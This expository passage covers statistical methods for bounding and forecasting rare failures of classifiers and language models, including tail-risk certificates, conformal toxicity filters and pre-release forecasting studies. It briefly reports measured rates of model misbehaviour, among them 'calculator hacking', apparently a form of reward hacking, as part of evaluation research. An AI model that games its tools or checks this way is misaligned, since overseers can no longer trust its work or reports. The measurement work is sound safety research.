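If the failure probability q is one in a million per query, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, while a billion queries produce about 1,000 failures. These sizes are realistic, since *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the use of deployed language models at billions per day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also predicts that events developers never observed in testing will become prominent after release.

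A system that passes every test can still fail many times when it is widely used. After N independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. For 10,000 tests this is 0.03%, which allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Wider use by itself doesn't make the system worse for any one user, and its successes grow in the same proportion as its failures.

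### How much do small changes matter?

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that deliberate or accidental shifts in the inputs can make catastrophic failures much more common. The evidence is strong for deliberate shifts, since attacks too small to change what an image shows nearly tripled the error rate of the CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier.

The worst case over a ball may greatly overstate the effect of ordinary drift. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's, and compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They estimate that the change of prompts alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The study covers a single pair of releases and only part of ChatGPT's traffic, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a sudden change of users or purpose.

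### From tail loss to error rate

The hinge loss is at least 1 on every error, so its CTE can't be lower than the CTE of the zero-one loss, which is min(1, R/α) for an error rate R. Write V for the worst-case CTE of the hinge loss over the ball. If V is below 1, then for every distribution Q in the ball,

$$R_Q\ \le\ \alpha V\ <\ \alpha.$$

At ε = 0.05 and α = 0.2, classifier C has a worst-case CTE of 0.80. This certifies an error rate below 20% for every distribution in the ball, and the sharper form of the inequality lowers the limit to 16%. Classifier D has a worst-case CTE of 1.05, which gives no certificate.

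D nevertheless meets the 20% limit. It misclassifies one of its ten points, and the other nine are 0.9 from the boundary, so the adversary can add only 0.05/0.9 = 5.6 percentage points, for a worst-case error rate of 15.6%. The certificate is therefore sufficient but not necessary for meeting the limit. D fails the certificate because its one error has a hinge loss of 1.5, and no rescaling of its weights would bring the worst-case CTE below 1.

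The certificate applies to any linear classifier, however it was trained, including one trained by ERM. The finding that minimising the CTE often returns the ERM classifier therefore doesn't weaken the certificate. But the certificate covers future data only if their distribution is in the ball.

The certificate is also too coarse for very rare failures. With p = 1, V includes the penalty ε‖w‖\*/α, so V can be below 1 only if α is larger than ε‖w‖\*. For C's weights and ε = 0.05, no error rate of 10% or less can be certified, even if every training loss is zero. With ‖w‖\* = 1, certifying a rate of one in a million requires a radius below one millionth. At p = ∞ the penalty is only ε‖w‖\*, so α can be arbitrarily small, but then the ball excludes every distribution in which even a few inputs move further than ε. The certificate therefore doesn't cover most of the failures that become numerous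 only at scale.

Errors can also be concentrated in one group when the overall error rate is low. Even if C's error rate is at most 16%, a group that makes up a fifth of cases could have an error rate of 80%.

### Buffered probability

One can also fix the loss and ask for the smallest α that qualifies. The buffered probability of exceedance of a threshold z is the tail fraction at which the CTE equals z. Rearranging the formula for the CTE gives

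$$\mathrm{bPOE}_z(L)=\min_{t<z}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(L-t)_+\big]}{z-t}.$$

Buffered failure probability comes from structural reliability, where R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Johannes Royset introduced it in *On Buffered Failure Probability in Design and Optimization of Structures* (2010). An engineer might calculate the probability that the load on a beam exceeds its strength, but this probability is the same whether the excess is slight or enormous. The buffered version is the total probability of the worst outcomes, with milder ones added until their average falls to the threshold. It is never smaller than the ordinary probability, and the difference grows with the size of the excess. Norton and Uryasev later applied it to classifiers, in a buffered version of the area under the ROC curve.

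For the hinge loss with z = 1, the buffered probability is an upper limit on the error rate. Over an order-1 ball, the worst case adds ε‖w‖\* to the numerator:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the sample | 0% | 10% |
| Buffered probability on the sample | 0% | 15.6% |
| Worst-case buffered probability, ε = 0.05 | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Worst-case error rate, ε = 0.05 | 14.3% | 15.6% |

The two values of 15.6% agree by coincidence. D's buffered probability on the sample is 15.6% because the 10% of cases it gets wrong, with a loss of 1.5, and another 5.6%, with a loss of 0.1, together have an average loss of 1. For C, which makes no errors on the sample, the worst-case buffered probability equals the exact worst-case error rate. For D it is 5.5 percentage points too high, again because D's one error is large.

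### Capping tail risk after training

Recent work on tail risk in deployed systems mostly concerns language models. It often adds a filter, a simple classifier that accepts or rejects each response, instead of retraining the model.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, tune such a filter to keep the CTE of toxicity below a target τ. They generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts with LLaMA 2 7B, an open language model, and removed poor or repetitive ones. A toxicity model scores the remaining responses, and the filter rejects those that score above a cut-off. The loss for a prompt is the highest human toxicity rating among the accepted responses, so raising the cut-off can never reduce it. The method picks the highest cut-off for which the sample CTE plus a margin for sampling error stays within τ at that cut-off and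 every lower one.

They tuned the filter on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, with tail fractions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 and targets from 0.15 to 0.35. The average CTE on the test prompts stayed within the target in every setting. The system must keep generating responses until one passes the filter, and it needed fewer when the automated scores agreed better with the human ratings. The "human" ratings came from another toxicity model, so the experiment tests the method's statistics more than its use with real people. The guarantee for the recommended version holds only for large samples and prompts from the same distribution as the tuning prompts.

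*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls the CTE in a similar way but also accounts for this calibration during training, which performed better than calibrating only afterwards. Its guarantee likewise doesn't cover distribution shifts, because it requires that the order of the losses carry no information.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop this requirement by adjusting the cut-off after every prompt. If round k has a loss r_k, a tail threshold t_k and a cut-off s_k, the next cut-off is

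$$s_{k+1}=s_k-\gamma\Big(t_k+\frac{(r_k-t_k)_+}{\alpha}-\tau\Big),$$

where γ is a step size. A second rule updates the tail threshold. With α = 0.15, τ = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and t_k = 0.05, a response with a toxicity of 0.2 lowers the cut-off by 0.0475, while a harmless one raises it by 0.0025. It takes 19 harmless responses to undo the effect of one toxic response.

For losses between 0 and 1, the CTE over T rounds provably exceeds τ by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the losses. The constants in the proof are large, so at α = 0.15 it takes more than 20,000 rounds to guarantee a CTE at most 0.1 above τ. The guarantee covers the run as a whole, so it allows serious harm early on. The method also needs a reliable toxicity rating after every round.

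In tests with Llama 3.2-3B, the adaptive method kept the conditional tail expectation (CTE) close to the target of 0.1 under steady conditions, a gradual increase in toxic responses, and sudden jumps. A fixed cut-off, tuned on the first 1,000 samples, kept the CTE well below the target in all three cases. The adaptive method therefore avoided needless rejections, but the tests included no case in which the fixed cut-off let too much harm through. Both filters can meet any target by rejecting everything, because a refusal counts as zero loss.

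### Forecasting rare failures

Limiting a tail loss requires examples of it, and a test may contain none. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by calculating its probability of producing the harmful output, even if the sampled response is harmless. They transform the ten largest probabilities, which in theory then form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend that line to larger numbers of queries.

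Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries typically has a probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each of the next two tenfold increases, it falls to about 1.8, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is a probability of about 1.7%.

The forecasting method was tested on several Claude models with computer-generated requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the largest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the normal distribution. The forecasts are useful for deciding where to look further, but a tenfold error is large for a safety limit. The test and deployment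 queries also came from the same distribution, so the results don't show how the method performs when the distribution shifts.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues forecast the frequency of misbehaviour directly. They take conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply, generate a new one with the model awaiting release, and have another model grade it. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But the forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, about one twenty-first of the actual rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real system. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not beat the assumption that each rate would stay as it was under the previous model, one of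 the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. For behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the forecasts had a smaller error than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

Outside auditors can try something similar with public conversations. OpenAI reports that 95% of forecasts made from WildChat, a public collection of chats, were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

Plain sampling is wasteful for still rarer failures, because finding one one-in-a-million failure takes about a million responses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift the sampling effort to partly written responses that look likely to end in failure. Other methods sample from an altered model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned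 LLMs* (2026) reports tests of this correction on computer code. When the altered model's failures overlapped little with the real ones, estimates were far below the true count, or far above it if one rare failure happened to appear and dominated the result.

### Harm, distance and catastrophe

A training loss is a poor measure of harm. A missed tumour with a signed margin of −0.1 has a hinge loss of 1.1, while a harmless false alarm with a margin of −3 has a loss of 4, so a tail criterion can concentrate on the wrong cases. Multiplying each case's loss by a harm score can correct this. An error with a score of z or more then has a weighted loss of at least z, so a worst-case CTE below z keeps the probability of such errors below α. However, someone has to supply the scores, and over an order-1 ball the largest score multiplies the penalty. A single case with a score of 1,000 can make it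 impossible to certify a limit on errors with a score of 10.

A Wasserstein ball around the training data covers only some inputs unlike those data, which is a limitation if the worst failures involve such inputs. At p = 1, the ball includes distributions in which a small enough share of cases has moved any given distance. It excludes those in which a larger share has moved that far, and the order-∞ ball excludes any move longer than its radius. Neither ball accounts for new conditions whose correct label is not on the classifier's list.

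The CTE can also hide a single catastrophe because it is an average. Suppose system X has a loss of 1 in 1% of cases and system Y has a loss of 10,000 in one case in a million, with no other losses in either.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CTE, α = 1% | 1 | 1 |
| CTE, α = 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| CTE, α = 0.0001% | 1 | 10,000 |

At α = 1% the two systems look the same. A smaller α separates them in theory, but a sample of 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing none of Y's failures, in which case Y looks perfect at every α. A moderately larger sample doesn't remove this objection either. OpenAI accepts the same limit for its simulations, which can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and still relies on adversarial testing to search for rarer failures.
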